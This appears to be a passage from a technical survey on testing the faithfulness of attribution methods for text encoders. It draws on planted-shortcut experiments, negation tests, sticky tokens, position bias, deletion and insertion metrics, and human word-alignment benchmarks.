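### Attribution as one piece of evidence

Opitz and colleagues, who include the lead developer of integrated Jacobians, defend attribution but accept that no method is guaranteed to be faithful, citing the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. They say users should not take any explanation as the only true one. They propose treating each method as an independent piece of evidence, useful for forming hypotheses about where a model fails.

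Their example is negation. Attribution scores are one of several kinds of evidence that similarity models give too little weight to words such as "not". Another is an experiment in which search models ranked documents that differed only by a negation. Most did no better than random ordering, and some did worse.

This is a reasonable defence, but it depends heavily on whether the methods are independent. Integrated gradients and Shapley values would give the same score for networks A and B, so their agreement would not help a user tell the two networks apart. BiLRP and integrated Jacobians both multiply word shares from the two texts, so they may share errors too. The ranking experiment is more convincing because it does not use attribution. The researchers changed the text and observed what the models did.

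Used this way, a highlight suggests which words to change, and the encoder's response to the change provides the evidence. The weakness is that nobody thinks to test the words left white, which included the letterhead in the council example.

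## Tests in which the right answer is known

In the council example, we could call the highlight on "cycle lane" unfaithful because we knew that the similarity came from the letterhead. With a real encoder, nobody knows in advance where the similarity comes from. Researchers therefore build a model whose behaviour they control, or change a text in a way whose effect they can measure, and then check whether the scores pick out the words that mattered.

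### Networks that copy a simple rule

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP, their method for scoring pairs, on a rule they wrote by hand. The rule counts the matches between two random sequences of six digits, so the correct explanation links only the matching digits. They trained a small network to reproduce the count as a dot product of two embeddings, and its error fell to 0.001. They then compared each method's table of scores with the table of correct links by treating both as long lists of numbers and taking their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the scores are proportional to the correct values.

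Two simple baselines failed to distinguish matching digits from other digits. Hessian × product came much closer to the right answer but added spurious negative scores. BiLRP removed most of these and was the most accurate. Its advantage came entirely from $\gamma$, the extra weight on positive contributions. Eberle and colleagues could tell that the best value of $\gamma$ was small but not zero only because they knew the right answer. The version for text encoders omits this extra weight, so the digit test is only indirect evidence for that version.

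Vasileiou and Eberle tested the text version in 2024. They trained a BERT encoder to predict how many nouns two sentences share, so the correct explanation links each shared noun to its copy in the other sentence. The average cosine similarity between the scores and these links was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for a direct comparison of token embeddings and 0.62 for Hessian × product. A cosine of 0.81 means that only about two thirds (0.81² ≈ 0.66) of the scores' squared size follows the correct pattern.

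Of the other two methods, comparing token embeddings did better, even though it linked repeated words whether or not they were nouns. Hessian × product concentrated much more on nouns, but it also produced many negative scores, which seem to have lowered its result more than the lack of selectivity lowered the other method's. A method can therefore do fairly well on this measure without detecting what the model was trained to do.

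The network had also not learned the task perfectly. On new sentences, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts, and its mean squared error of 0.87 corresponds to a typical error of nearly one noun. If the network sometimes counts a shared verb, a faithful method will highlight that verb and score lower as a result. Some of the gap between 0.81 and 1 may therefore come from the network's errors rather than the method's. Neither test included integrated Jacobians.

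Both tests assume that a network with the right outputs reaches them in the expected way. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this assumption by setting every weight by hand. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads a text one symbol at a time. Hao built two that detect whether a string contains certain letters in order, such as an "a" somewhere before a "b". They classify every string identically, but one keeps running counts of the letters and the other moves between a fixed set of states.

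Their highlights still differed greatly. For the counting network, integrated gradients mostly coloured the letters that formed a pair. For the state network, they showed no obvious pattern, while gradient times input and LRP coloured only the last letter. Hao then removed letters in order of their scores until no pair was left. With integrated gradients, this meant removing 47.5 per cent of the string for the counting network, close to the best possible 42.7 per cent. For the state network it meant removing 94.9 per cent, about the same as when letters were removed at random.

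Even in these tests, the right answer is sometimes debatable. In "aacb", Hao expects highlights on both "a"s and the "b". Blanking out one letter at a time gives each "a" a score of zero in the counting network, because the other "a" still precedes the "b". Hao treats this as a failure to find relevant letters, but zero is the correct effect of removing either "a" alone.

### Shortcuts planted in training data

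A classifier can learn to rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in its training data but has nothing to do with the task. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, researchers at Google planted such cues. They copied real texts, such as film reviews, inserted an invented token at a random place and set the label according to the token, regardless of the content. These copies enlarged each dataset by 20 per cent.

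Two checks confirmed that the networks used the planted tokens. Networks trained on the enlarged data labelled at least 99.7 per cent of new planted examples correctly, while networks trained only on the original data labelled 50 per cent correctly, the chance rate. The noun-counting test has no equivalent of the second check. Sarpong and Commey value this design because it shows what the model relies on, which human annotations alone cannot show.

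The researchers also planted pairs of tokens whose order determined the label, so neither token was informative by itself. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for long film reviews. "Gradient length" scores a word by the length of its gradient vector and ignores the sign. LIME hides random sets of words and estimates each word's effect by regression.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
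|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

All four methods look perfect when tested only on single tokens in LSTMs, but their results differ on the ordered pair. Gradient length is the best method for BERT, even though it is not complete, and the worst for the LSTM. All these figures come from one training run per network.

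The choice of reference input also had a large effect. The integrated gradients results for BERT in the table use a mask token as the reference. Precision for a single token fell from 0.99 to 0.59 with a reference of zeros, and to 0.28 with padding. But in shorter reviews, padding did slightly better than the mask, at 0.79 against 0.71. Integrated Jacobians use padding as their reference, so they should be tested in this way too.

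### Sentences with and without "not"

Researchers can also test a method by changing one word in a text, which is much easier than building a network. Möller and colleagues compared 87 sentences containing "not" with the same sentences without it. They expected "not" to receive a negative score, since it reverses the meaning. Its total score was negative in only about 16 per cent of cases for the unmodified encoder, and in 9 per cent for the retrained encoder whose scores add up exactly.

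They also wrote sentences using 23 sets of three adjectives. For example, they paired "This house is beautiful" once with "This house is pretty" and once with "This house is ugly". Pairs of opposites generally scored lower than pairs of synonyms, but rarely below zero.

Möller and colleagues take the results for "not" as further evidence that sentence encoders mostly ignore negation. The same results would appear if the encoders handled negation well and the method failed to detect it. The sign of the score may also measure something other than whether the encoder handles negation.

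In this test, deleting "not" makes the two texts identical and raises their similarity to 1. Leave-one-out would therefore give "not" a negative score in all 87 cases, or zero if the encoder ignored the word completely. Pair scores measure a word's share of the similarity, which can be positive even when the word lowers the similarity, as with "bank" in "river bank flooded". Suppose a sentence has the embedding (1, 0), and adding "not" changes it to (0.6, 0.8). The similarity between the two versions is 0.6. If "not" supplies (0.1, 0.8) of the new embedding and the other words supply (0.5, 0), the score of "not" is +0.1, even though the encoder reacts strongly to negation and the arithmetic is correct.

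Evidence that does not use attribution is therefore essential. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested several encoders, including all-mpnet-base-v2, the unmodified encoder that Möller and colleagues used. Each encoder had to place a sentence nearer to a close paraphrase than to its negated version. All-mpnet-base-v2 succeeded in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a harder benchmark that combines negation with antonyms and offers three choices, it scored 31 per cent, slightly below chance.

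These figures may make the encoder look somewhat worse than it is. A negation usually changes one or two words, while a paraphrase replaces many, so an encoder that reacts to any change in wording will place the negation closer to the original. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, controlled for this by comparing reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The two best of nine encoder set-ups gave the paraphrase the higher similarity in 79 to 90 per cent of comparisons, while others stayed near chance. The test had only ten pairs per condition, but it suggests that the result depends heavily on the encoder.

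An embedding can also encode "not" without the word affecting similarity much. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines a model that embeds images and text together. Adding "not" to a phrase shifted its embedding by about 31 per cent of the embedding's length, and the shifts for different phrases pointed in similar directions (average cosine 0.62). Cao found something comparable in all-mpnet-base-v2. Using 200 training examples to give more weight to the coordinates that distinguish negations raised the model's accuracy on the harder benchmark from 32 to 45 per cent.

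The small scores for "not" in the unmodified encoder are probably about right, because its cosine similarity makes little use of negation. They do not show that the embedding contains no trace of the word. In this test, "not" cannot have made the sentences more similar, so the results do not support reading a positive score as a sign that it did.

Another way to tell the model's errors from the method's is to improve the model and check whether the scores change as expected. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) makes this comparison for a model that matches chest X-rays with text. In one prompt containing a negation, the negating token's share of the attribution was 0.107 before extra training, 0.112 after one kind of training and 0.127 after training with opposite descriptions. The share rose as expected, but the changes are small and come from a single prompt.

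If only one of two sentences contains "not", highlights in the other also cannot mark its absence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a related difficulty with scores for a model's internal features. In 100 pairs of texts with known edits, Shapley-based scores ranked the affected features above randomly chosen ones 79 per cent of the time when the edit inserted words, but only 52 per cent of the time when it removed them, which is almost the same as guessing.

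### Negative scores that balance positive ones

Negative scores are also unreliable when they do appear. Möller and colleagues added up the positive and negative scores separately for each sentence pair. In the retrained encoder, the positive scores sometimes came to more than 1, the highest possible similarity. All the scores for a pair must add up to its similarity. If the positive scores come to 1.3 and the similarity is 0.8, the negative scores must come to −0.5, even if no words in the two texts contradict each other.

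Möller and colleagues suggest that encoders score matching words too highly and offset this with negative scores on neutral pairs. For the unmodified encoder, the corresponding limit is about 2, because its total includes an extra 1, and its positive scores exceeded that limit considerably more often. The researchers could not tell whether the approximation or the encoder caused this, and they warn that negative scores are not entirely reliable even with the exact method.

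A blue cell in a token-pair matrix may therefore mark a conflict in meaning or balance a red cell elsewhere. A user can check by replacing one of the two words and embedding the text again. If the pair "ugly" and "beautiful" lowers the similarity, replacing "ugly" with "pretty" should raise it.

### Sticky tokens

Some tokens change similarities in a way that has little to do with meaning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, studied tokens that pull the similarity of almost any two texts towards a typical value when someone inserts them repeatedly. In one encoder, Sentence-T5, the Romanian word "lucrarea" pulls similarities towards about 0.8. Chen and colleagues call a token $t$ sticky if, for all texts $s_1$ and $s_2$,

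$$\big|\cos\big(e(s_1),\,e(s_2+n\text{ copies of }t)\big)-\mu\big|\le\epsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the average similarity between the model's token embeddings and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. They used $n=8$ and tried adding the copies at the start, at the end and at random places. Since nobody can test all texts, they checked the definition on a large collection of sentence pairs, and found 868 sticky tokens in 40 models. Many were fragments of non-English words or special markers, such as the one for the end of a text.

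On a medical search benchmark, inserting sticky tokens cut Sentence-T5's score from 28.6 to 13.7, while inserting ordinary tokens cut it only to 28.5. The score of a larger model, UAE-Large-V1, barely fell. In the middle layers of Sentence-T5, other tokens often gave a sticky token more than 40 per cent of their attention. If the sticky token dominates the embedding, texts that contain it have nearly the same embedding, whatever else they contain.

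A highlight might not reveal this. Leave-one-out deletes one copy of "lucrarea" at a time and leaves the other seven, which may be enough to keep the embedding where it is. Each copy would then score close to zero, for the same reason as the two "a"s in Hao's example. Deleting all eight copies together would reveal the effect. Scores from a middle layer could also mislead, because some of the sticky token's influence would show up as highlighting on ordinary words.

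Integrated gradients or pair scores traced back to the input have a better chance of revealing a sticky token. It might show up in a matrix as a row with positive scores for nearly every word of the other text, related or not. But a program that hides special markers to tidy the display would also hide any that are sticky. A sticky token also lowers the similarity of two texts that start out more similar than $\mu$, so a user can't find it just by looking for the darkest positive colour.

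### Where a passage sits in a document

The position of a passage also affects the embedding. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted meaningless placeholder text into documents and compared the new embeddings with the originals. For the most sensitive group of encoders, adding text a fifth as long as the document reduced the similarity to the original to 0.82 when the text was at the beginning and 0.97 when it was at the end. For the least sensitive group, the similarities were 0.98 and almost 1. Removing sentences from the beginning also changed the embedding more than removing them from the end.

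Writers often put important information first, which could explain part of this. Lee and colleagues therefore shuffled the sentences and estimated how much weight each one had in the document's embedding. Earlier sentences still had more weight, but the correlations were weak, from −0.08 to −0.13, so position explained less than 2 per cent of the differences in weight between sentences. Lee and colleagues suspect that encoders learn this bias because training programs cut off the ends of long texts.

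Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, produced position bias deliberately. They trained eight language models for search on documents where the answer to the query was always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or equally often in each position. All eight searched best when the answer was in the position that training had favoured. Balanced training reduced sensitivity to position by 56 to 87 per cent. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) cites a benchmark that found the bias in ten leading embedding models, with stronger effects in longer documents.

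A faithful highlight would reflect this bias by giving the opening of a document darker colours. The reader would still have trouble noticing the bias, because the opening would also be dark if it contained the main point. Only a comparison can separate the two explanations. If a paragraph loses most of its colour when someone moves it from the beginning to the end, part of its original colour came from its position.

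The models that Yu and colleagues trained would be a good test for highlighting methods. Given the same query and document, a faithful method should favour earlier passages for the model trained on beginnings and later passages for the model trained on endings. If the highlights were the same for both models, the method would be missing an effect that is clear in the search results.

### From built cases to ordinary encoders

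A failure on a built case is easier to interpret than a success. If a method misses a planted token that determines every label, we have little reason to trust it to detect subtler influences in the same kind of network. A success shows only that the method can find one kind of cue in one kind of network, and the results for LSTMs and BERT show that such successes can transfer poorly. Hao points out that we don't know what kind of computation an ordinary trained network performs, so we can't tell whether it is closer to the counting network or to the state network.

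Planted cues are also unusually strong. A single invented token determines the label, whereas the similarity of two letters to a council usually depends on many words that each contribute a little. A method that reliably finds the invented token may still rank these weaker words badly.

A constructed test is most useful when it resembles the intended use. A developer who worries about letterheads could train a copy of the council's encoder to place letters with a planted letterhead close together, check that it does so even when their subjects differ, and see whether the highlights find the letterhead. The developer should repeat this with a cue made of two separate phrases, since methods that find single tokens often miss pairs. Passing both tests would be a good reason to use the method to find letterheads in encoders of that type. It would be much weaker evidence about the colours on "cycle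 lane" in the original encoder, which never had the extra training.

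## Tests that remove words and comparisons between methods

Planting a letterhead tests whether a method can find letterheads in an encoder trained to use them. To check a highlight in the encoder people use, a developer can delete the highlighted words and measure how far the embedding moves. If those words matter as much as their colours suggest, the embedding should move further than when other words are deleted. This perturbation test requires only the scores and some extra runs of the encoder, without retraining or human annotation.

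### Measuring removal by distance

The standard measures come from work on classifiers, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set them out side by side. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted label for the text $x$, and let $R$ be the highlighted words, for example the five with the highest scores. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the highlighted words disappear. Sufficiency is the fall when everything else disappears:

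$$\text{comp}=p(x)-p(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{suff}=p(x)-p(x_{R}).$$

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The second name is unfortunate, because a low value means that the words suffice.

An embedding has no predicted label, so the natural outcome is the distance that it moves:

$$\text{comp}=1-\cos\big(e(x),e(x_{\setminus R})\big),\qquad \text{suff}=1-\cos\big(e(x),e(x_{R})\big).$$

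If the highlight explains a particular target $g$, such as the similarity to a search query, the test should measure the change in $g$ instead. For a signed target, the best sufficiency is zero, so a lower score is not always better. In the toy encoder that averages fixed word vectors, "river bank flooded" has a similarity of 0.89 to "heavy rain", while "river" alone has a similarity of 1. The sufficiency of "river" is therefore −0.11, which is below zero even though the word fails to reproduce the value for the whole text.

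Both measures depend on how many words $R$ contains. A deletion curve avoids choosing a number by recording the outcome as words are removed one at a time, highest score first. An insertion curve starts from an empty or masked text and puts the words back in the same order. The average height of the curve, or the area under it, summarises the result. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for both curves and for tests that stop when the classifier changes its label. For a search engine, the equivalent of a changed label would be a document dropping out of the top ten results.

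The toy encoder stores (0, 6) for "river", (6, 3) for "bank" and (0, 3) for "flooded", which average to (2, 4), the embedding of the whole text. Removing "bank" changes the embedding to (0, 4.5), at a distance of 0.11 from the original. Keeping only "bank" gives (6, 3), at a distance of 0.20. The table compares two rankings of the words.

| Ranking | One word deleted | Two deleted | Average | One word inserted | Two inserted | Average |
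|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank, river, flooded | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| river, bank, flooded | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

A good ranking produces large distances on deletion and small ones on insertion. The deletion curve favours the ranking that starts with "bank", because "bank" is the only word with a money component and no other word can replace it. The insertion curve favours the ranking that starts with "river", because the money component of "bank" alone is far too large to represent the whole text. The two tests therefore disagree even on a three-word text with an encoder whose workings we know completely.

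Deletion curves also undervalue repeated words, much as leave-one-out does. If a letter mentions the cycle lane six times and a ranking puts all six mentions first, the curve may not change until several of them have been deleted.

### Adding words back in order of relevance

Vasileiou and Eberle ran an insertion test of this kind on real sentences in their 2024 study of BiLRP, the layer-by-layer method for pair scores. For each pair of sentences, they summed each row of the token-pair matrix and ranked the tokens of one sentence by their totals. They replaced that sentence with a row of mask tokens and restored the real tokens in steps of 4 per cent, most relevant first. After each step they measured the straight-line distance to the embedding of the full sentence. They did the same for the other sentence and averaged the curves.

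The test covered two models trained for similarity, Sentence-BERT and SGPT, and two that were not, BERT and its multilingual version. SGPT is built on a left-to-right language model and has no mask token, so its curves started from a sequence of space tokens. The table shows the areas under the curves for 1,379 pairs of general English sentences. Lower is better, but figures are comparable only within a row because the models' embeddings differ in scale.

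| Model | Random order | Direct comparison of token embeddings | Hessian × product | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| Multilingual BERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| Sentence-BERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| SGPT | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |

BiLRP had the smallest area for every model and also on 100 pairs of biomedical sentences. All these differences were statistically significant. Its advantage over a random order ranged from 24 per cent for BERT to 7 per cent for SGPT. The other two methods barely improved on a random order. For BERT, both did worse than a random order on both sets of sentences, although they had recovered part of the correct pattern in the noun-counting test.

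This is fairly strong evidence that BiLRP ranks words better than those two methods do. The test provides little evidence about individual word pairs, because adding up each row discards the information about which word goes with which. The two toy encoders for "flood insurance" and "storm cover" had different cells but the same row totals, so they would get the same curve.

The test also measures the distance to the sentence's own full embedding, while BiLRP's row totals explain the similarity to the other sentence. In the toy example, a ranking that correctly puts "river" first for the similarity to "heavy rain" does worse on the deletion test than one that puts "bank" first. Measuring how quickly the similarity to the other sentence approached its final value would have matched the scores better. The comparison also leaves out integrated Jacobians and leave-one-out. Leave-one-out would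 be especially useful to include because it takes far less computation than BiLRP.

### Texts that nobody would write

After a deletion test has removed half the words of a letter, the encoder receives something like "write cycle Road since". It wasn't trained on such texts, and nobody knows how it should embed them. The embedding may change because the words about the letter's subject are gone or because the remaining text is no longer a coherent letter. Shanklin and colleagues cite several studies in which such inputs affected evaluations of attribution methods.

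One remedy is to compare deleting the highlighted words with deleting the same number of random words. Suppose that deleting "cycle lane" moves an embedding by 0.20, and deleting two random words moves it by 0.15 on average. Most of the 0.20 is then probably damage that deleting any two words would cause. But the comparison works only if deleting any word does the same amount of damage, and removing a verb can damage a sentence much more than removing an adjective.

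Special markers make this problem worse. BERT's input format puts a separator marker at the end of a text, and in averaged BERT embeddings, pairs of these markers receive the strongest positive BiLRP scores. If Vasileiou and Eberle's test restored markers as well as words, a ranking by BiLRP would have restored the markers early. Part of BiLRP's advantage for BERT could then come from repairing the input format. Keeping the markers in place throughout the test would show whether it does.

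Another remedy is to replace words with mask tokens instead of deleting them, which preserves the length of the text and the positions of the other words. But an encoder may not treat masks as neutral, which is also a problem when they are used as reference inputs. Even BERT's original training did not prepare it for texts that consist mostly of masks.

A language model could instead fill each gap with a plausible word, so that the text stays readable. But a good language model often puts the deleted word back. After "a new cycle", it may well restore "lane", and the test then shows no effect. If it inserts "shop", the embedding moves partly because "lane" is gone and partly because the letter is now about a shop. Averaging over many fillers reduces the influence of each one but requires many more runs.

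The most thorough repair is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researcher also deletes the highlighted words from the training texts and trains a new model on them, so that texts with missing words are normal for it. If the new model performs much worse, the words contained information that it needed. But this does not show whether the original model used those words. Suppose an encoder recognises letters from a residents' association only by their letterhead, although the address at the bottom would work equally well. A faithful highlight marks the letterhead. After the letterhead is removed, a retrained encoder can learn to use the address and perform as well as before, so ROAR would make the highlight look wrong. ROAR also requires a separate training run for every combination of method and proportion of deleted words, so comparing four methods at five proportions means training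 twenty encoders.

If a search model adds up matches between tokens, researchers can remove a word's contribution from the score without damaging the text. *Beyond the Final Embedding* does this in an example from a system that searches an assistant's stored conversations ("memories"). The system combines the similarity of the whole texts with a second score for matching tokens. For each query token, it finds the 64 most similar tokens across all the memories, and a memory that contains one of them gets credit above a common minimum. In the example, whole-text similarity alone ranked the relevant memory 28th, and the combined score ranked it first.

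Removing the extra credit from six of the query's tokens, for all memories at once, dropped the memory from first place to 32nd. Those six matches can therefore explain its entire rise from 28th. Removing the credit from "progress" alone left it in first place, because the other five matches were enough to keep it there. A test that removed one token at a time would have shown that "progress" had no effect on the rank, even though its match with "come" in "how far I've come" was genuine.

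This result concerns the scoring formula, not the wording of the query. The program did not encode a shorter query, so the vectors of the remaining tokens still contained information from the six. If a user had left those words out, the other vectors would have changed too, and the memory could have ranked anywhere. The result is also a single example, with tokens chosen for display. Removing the credit from six other tokens would show whether these six mattered more than others.

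### Each method wins its own test

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on which words a method ranks highest. A third measure, infidelity, also uses the sizes of the scores. It removes words at random and compares the change in the target with the change that the scores predict. With $s_j$ for the score of word $j$, and $R$ for the words removed,

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\Big(\sum_{j\in R}s_j-\big[g(x)-g(x_{\setminus R})\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

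Lower values are better. The result depends heavily on which words the test removes, as the earlier example of "not good" shows. The target is −0.6 for "not good", 1 for "good" and 0 for "not" or an empty text.

| Words removed | Actual value of $g(x)-g(x_{\setminus R})$ | Prediction from Shapley values | Prediction from leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1.6 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| good | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
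| both | −0.6 | −0.6 | −2.2 |

If the test removes one word at a time, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0 and Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.64. If it always removes both words, Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and leave-one-out has an infidelity of 2.56. Both results are expected, because the first test repeats the definition of leave-one-out and the second checks only the total. Sarpong and Commey likewise object to using the total as a measure of faithfulness, because complete methods pass trivially and all others are penalised.

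Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Guo and colleagues provide detailed figures for text classifiers that bear on how often this happens in practice, covering eight established attribution methods and ten measures. The table shows results for five of the methods on film reviews, using a classifier with the same basic design as BERT. Occlusion is a form of leave-one-out that replaces a word instead of deleting it. The scores track the classifier's confidence, so high insertion scores and low deletion scores are good.

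| Method | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.819 | 0.655 |
| LIME | 0.817 | 0.638 |
| Plain gradients | 0.770 | 0.363 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.766 | 0.307 |
| Occlusion | 0.760 | 0.210 |

Apart from ties, the insertion and deletion tests rank the eight methods in opposite orders. KernelSHAP is best on insertion and worst on deletion, and the reverse is true of occlusion, so a researcher who reported only one of the tests would recommend either method depending on the test.

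KernelSHAP and LIME scored best on insertion but poorly on deletion. Guo and colleagues gave them only ten samples per text, for reviews of up to 200 tokens. Ten samples are too few to separate the effects of 200 words, so the poor deletion scores probably reflect the small number of samples more than the methods themselves. The lead on insertion is harder to explain, given how rough the word scores must be. Insertion results range only from 0.760 to 0.819, so the test may simply be too weak to distinguish between rankings for this classifier.

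The reversal did not occur on news articles with an LSTM classifier, where occlusion ranked first of the eight methods on deletion and second on insertion, and LIME ranked third on deletion and first on insertion. All these results concern classifiers, and the two tests might agree more or less for encoders. A developer can check by computing both curves, since most of the work is producing the scores.

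Guo and colleagues argue that the conflict between measures is avoidable in principle. They prove that a set of scores is best on all ten measures at once if its sums correlate as well as possible with the effects of removal for every collection of word sets. Such scores may not exist, and the phrase "not good" shows why. Deleting "not" moves the target by 1.6, but deleting both words moves it by only 0.6. Scores in their framework are never negative, so the total for both words cannot be lower than the score for "not" alone. The proof therefore does not help when words interact this way, which is when people most need an explanation.

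They also trained a network to produce highlights, and it had or tied for the best average rank on all twelve of their tasks. But they trained it on explanations filtered using the same ten measures, then trained it further to match the effects of removing words. Good results on those measures therefore show that the training worked. An independent test, such as one with a planted cue, would be needed to show that the highlights are more faithful.

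In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) concludes that no single measure is enough for all tasks. Shanklin and colleagues go further and argue that "faithful" leaves open which inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. The intended use has to justify these choices. A single "faithfulness" score measures at most one of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which suit different uses. Comprehensiveness suits a council officer who suspects that a letterhead drives the similarity between two letters and wants to know what happens without it. Sufficiency suits someone who shortens search queries and wants to know which words would find the same documents by themselves.

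### How far two sets of scores agree

Disagreement between tests would matter less if the methods produced nearly the same highlights. Möller and colleagues checked whether the exact and approximate versions of integrated Jacobians do. They trained the shifted encoder and the ordinary one the same way on sentence similarity, then compared their token-pair matrices.

At layer eleven, the last one examined, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.81 for sentence pairs with similarity above 0.75. For all pairs above 0.5, it averaged 0.60 at layer ten and 0.40 at layer nine, the layer used for much of the paper's analysis.

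A rank correlation counts every cell of the matrix, including hundreds of tiny scores whose order is mostly noise. The highest-scoring pairs matched more closely. About nine of the top ten pairs were the same in both matrices at layer eleven, and seven or eight were the same at layer eight. A reader who looks only at the top pairs would therefore see mostly the same ones with either version, at least for similar sentences.

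The two versions disagreed on sentences with little in common. This may be because padding adds an extra 1 to the approximate total. That 1 is a little over half of the total at a similarity of 0.8 but about 91% at 0.1, where the colours mostly reflect the padding. The approximate version is therefore least reliable for explaining why a search engine considered two texts unrelated.

The comparison involves two separately trained encoders, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between them rather than errors in the approximation. One could estimate how much disagreement retraining alone causes by training the exact encoder twice with different random seeds and comparing the two sets of exact scores.

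Two matrices may share their darkest cells, but those cells may not account for the similarity. Large positive and negative scores can cancel, so the sum of the strongest 5 per cent of cells varies widely between sentence pairs, and Möller and colleagues point out that it can be negative. The standard deviation of the sum fell below 2 percentage points only when 92 per cent of the cells were included. In a matrix for two 15-token sentences, which has 225 cells, the strongest 5 per cent is 11 cells and 92 per cent is about 207.

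Suppose that two sentences have a similarity of 0.8 and the three darkest cells contain +0.5, +0.4 and −0.6. A program that shows only these cells displays scores that add up to 0.3 and hides the pale cells, which add up to the other 0.5. A perturbation test that removes only the words in the darkest cells would miss the pale cells too. Printing the sum of the visible scores next to the similarity would at least tell the reader how much the highlight leaves out.

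## Comparison with words that people have matched

Vasileiou and Eberle's insertion test could not show whether a method pairs the right words. For that, researchers often use human judgement as the standard. People read two texts and mark which words or phrases correspond. A program turns a method's token-pair matrix into a list of links, and the test counts how many links the two lists share. Precision $P$ is the share of the program's links that people also marked, and recall $R$ is the share of people's links that the program found. The usual summary is

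$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

### What the annotators marked

A widely used English dataset for this is iSTS (interpretable semantic textual similarity), described in *Why do you say they are similar?* (Lopez-Gazpio, Maritxalar and colleagues, 2016). Annotators split the sentences in 756 pairs of news headlines and 750 pairs of image captions into short phrases, called chunks, and linked the chunks that correspond, starting with the clearest cases. They gave each link a similarity score of up to 5 and a label for the relation. These are the links for one pair of headlines.

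| First headline | Second headline | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | similar | 4 |
| killed | killed | equivalent | 5 |
| in bus accident | in road accident | first is more specific | 4 |
| in Pakistan | in NW Pakistan | second is more specific | 4 |

Each chunk could be linked to only one other chunk, partly because of limitations in the annotation software. According to *IISCNLP at SemEval-2016 Task 2* (2016), a later round of the task allowed links between several chunks at once. Two annotators marked the same 20 pairs, a small sample, and their links agreed with an F1 of 0.91 for headlines and 1.00 for captions.

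The human annotations are coarser than a token-pair matrix because they can link whole chunks. The scoring program spreads each link over all the word pairs in the two chunks, so linking "in bus accident" with "in road accident" produces nine correct pairs, including "in" with "accident". A link also doesn't mean that the two words make the texts more alike. The annotators linked "soar" with "slump" because they are opposites in corresponding places. An encoder that represents this opposition may give the pair a negative score. A program that keeps only high scores will then miss the link, and the method will be penalized even though it described the encoder correctly.

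Much of the task is also easy. A simple baseline by Lopez-Gazpio and colleagues, which links chunks that share identical words, reached an F1 of 0.67 on headlines and 0.71 on captions, even though it had to find the chunks itself.

### Turning a matrix into links

A matrix has a score for every pair of words, but people mark only a few pairs as matches, so a program needs a rule for choosing pairs. One such rule, mutual best match, keeps a pair only if each word is the other's highest-scoring partner.

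Optimal transport chooses all the links together. It gives every word a weight and moves the weight of one text onto the words of the other at the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{P\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_j P_{ij}=a_i,\quad\sum_i P_{ij}=b_j.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the words' weights, $P_{ij}$ is the weight moved from word $i$ to word $j$, and the cost $C_{ij}$ is low where the attribution score is high. The program links words $i$ and $j$ when $P_{ij}$ exceeds a threshold.

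The following invented matrix compares "the dog sleeps" with its German translation.

| | der | Hund | schläft |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| dog | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| sleeps | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

All three English words score highest with "Hund" (dog), and "Hund" scores highest with "dog". Mutual best match therefore finds only the link between "dog" and "Hund", which gives it a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5.

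With optimal transport, each word has one unit of weight, so "Hund" can be matched with only one English word. Of the six ways to pair the words, the correct one has the highest total score, $0.08+0.16+0.10=0.34$. The next best, which swaps the matches for "dog" and "sleeps", scores 0.30. Transport therefore finds all three links, and its F1 is 1.

The same constraint causes errors when a word has no counterpart. Suppose the German text ended in "dort" (there) instead of "schläft", with a score of 0.01 in every cell of that column. The weight of "sleeps" would still have to go somewhere, and the best complete pairing would link it to "dort". Mutual best match would leave both words unlinked.

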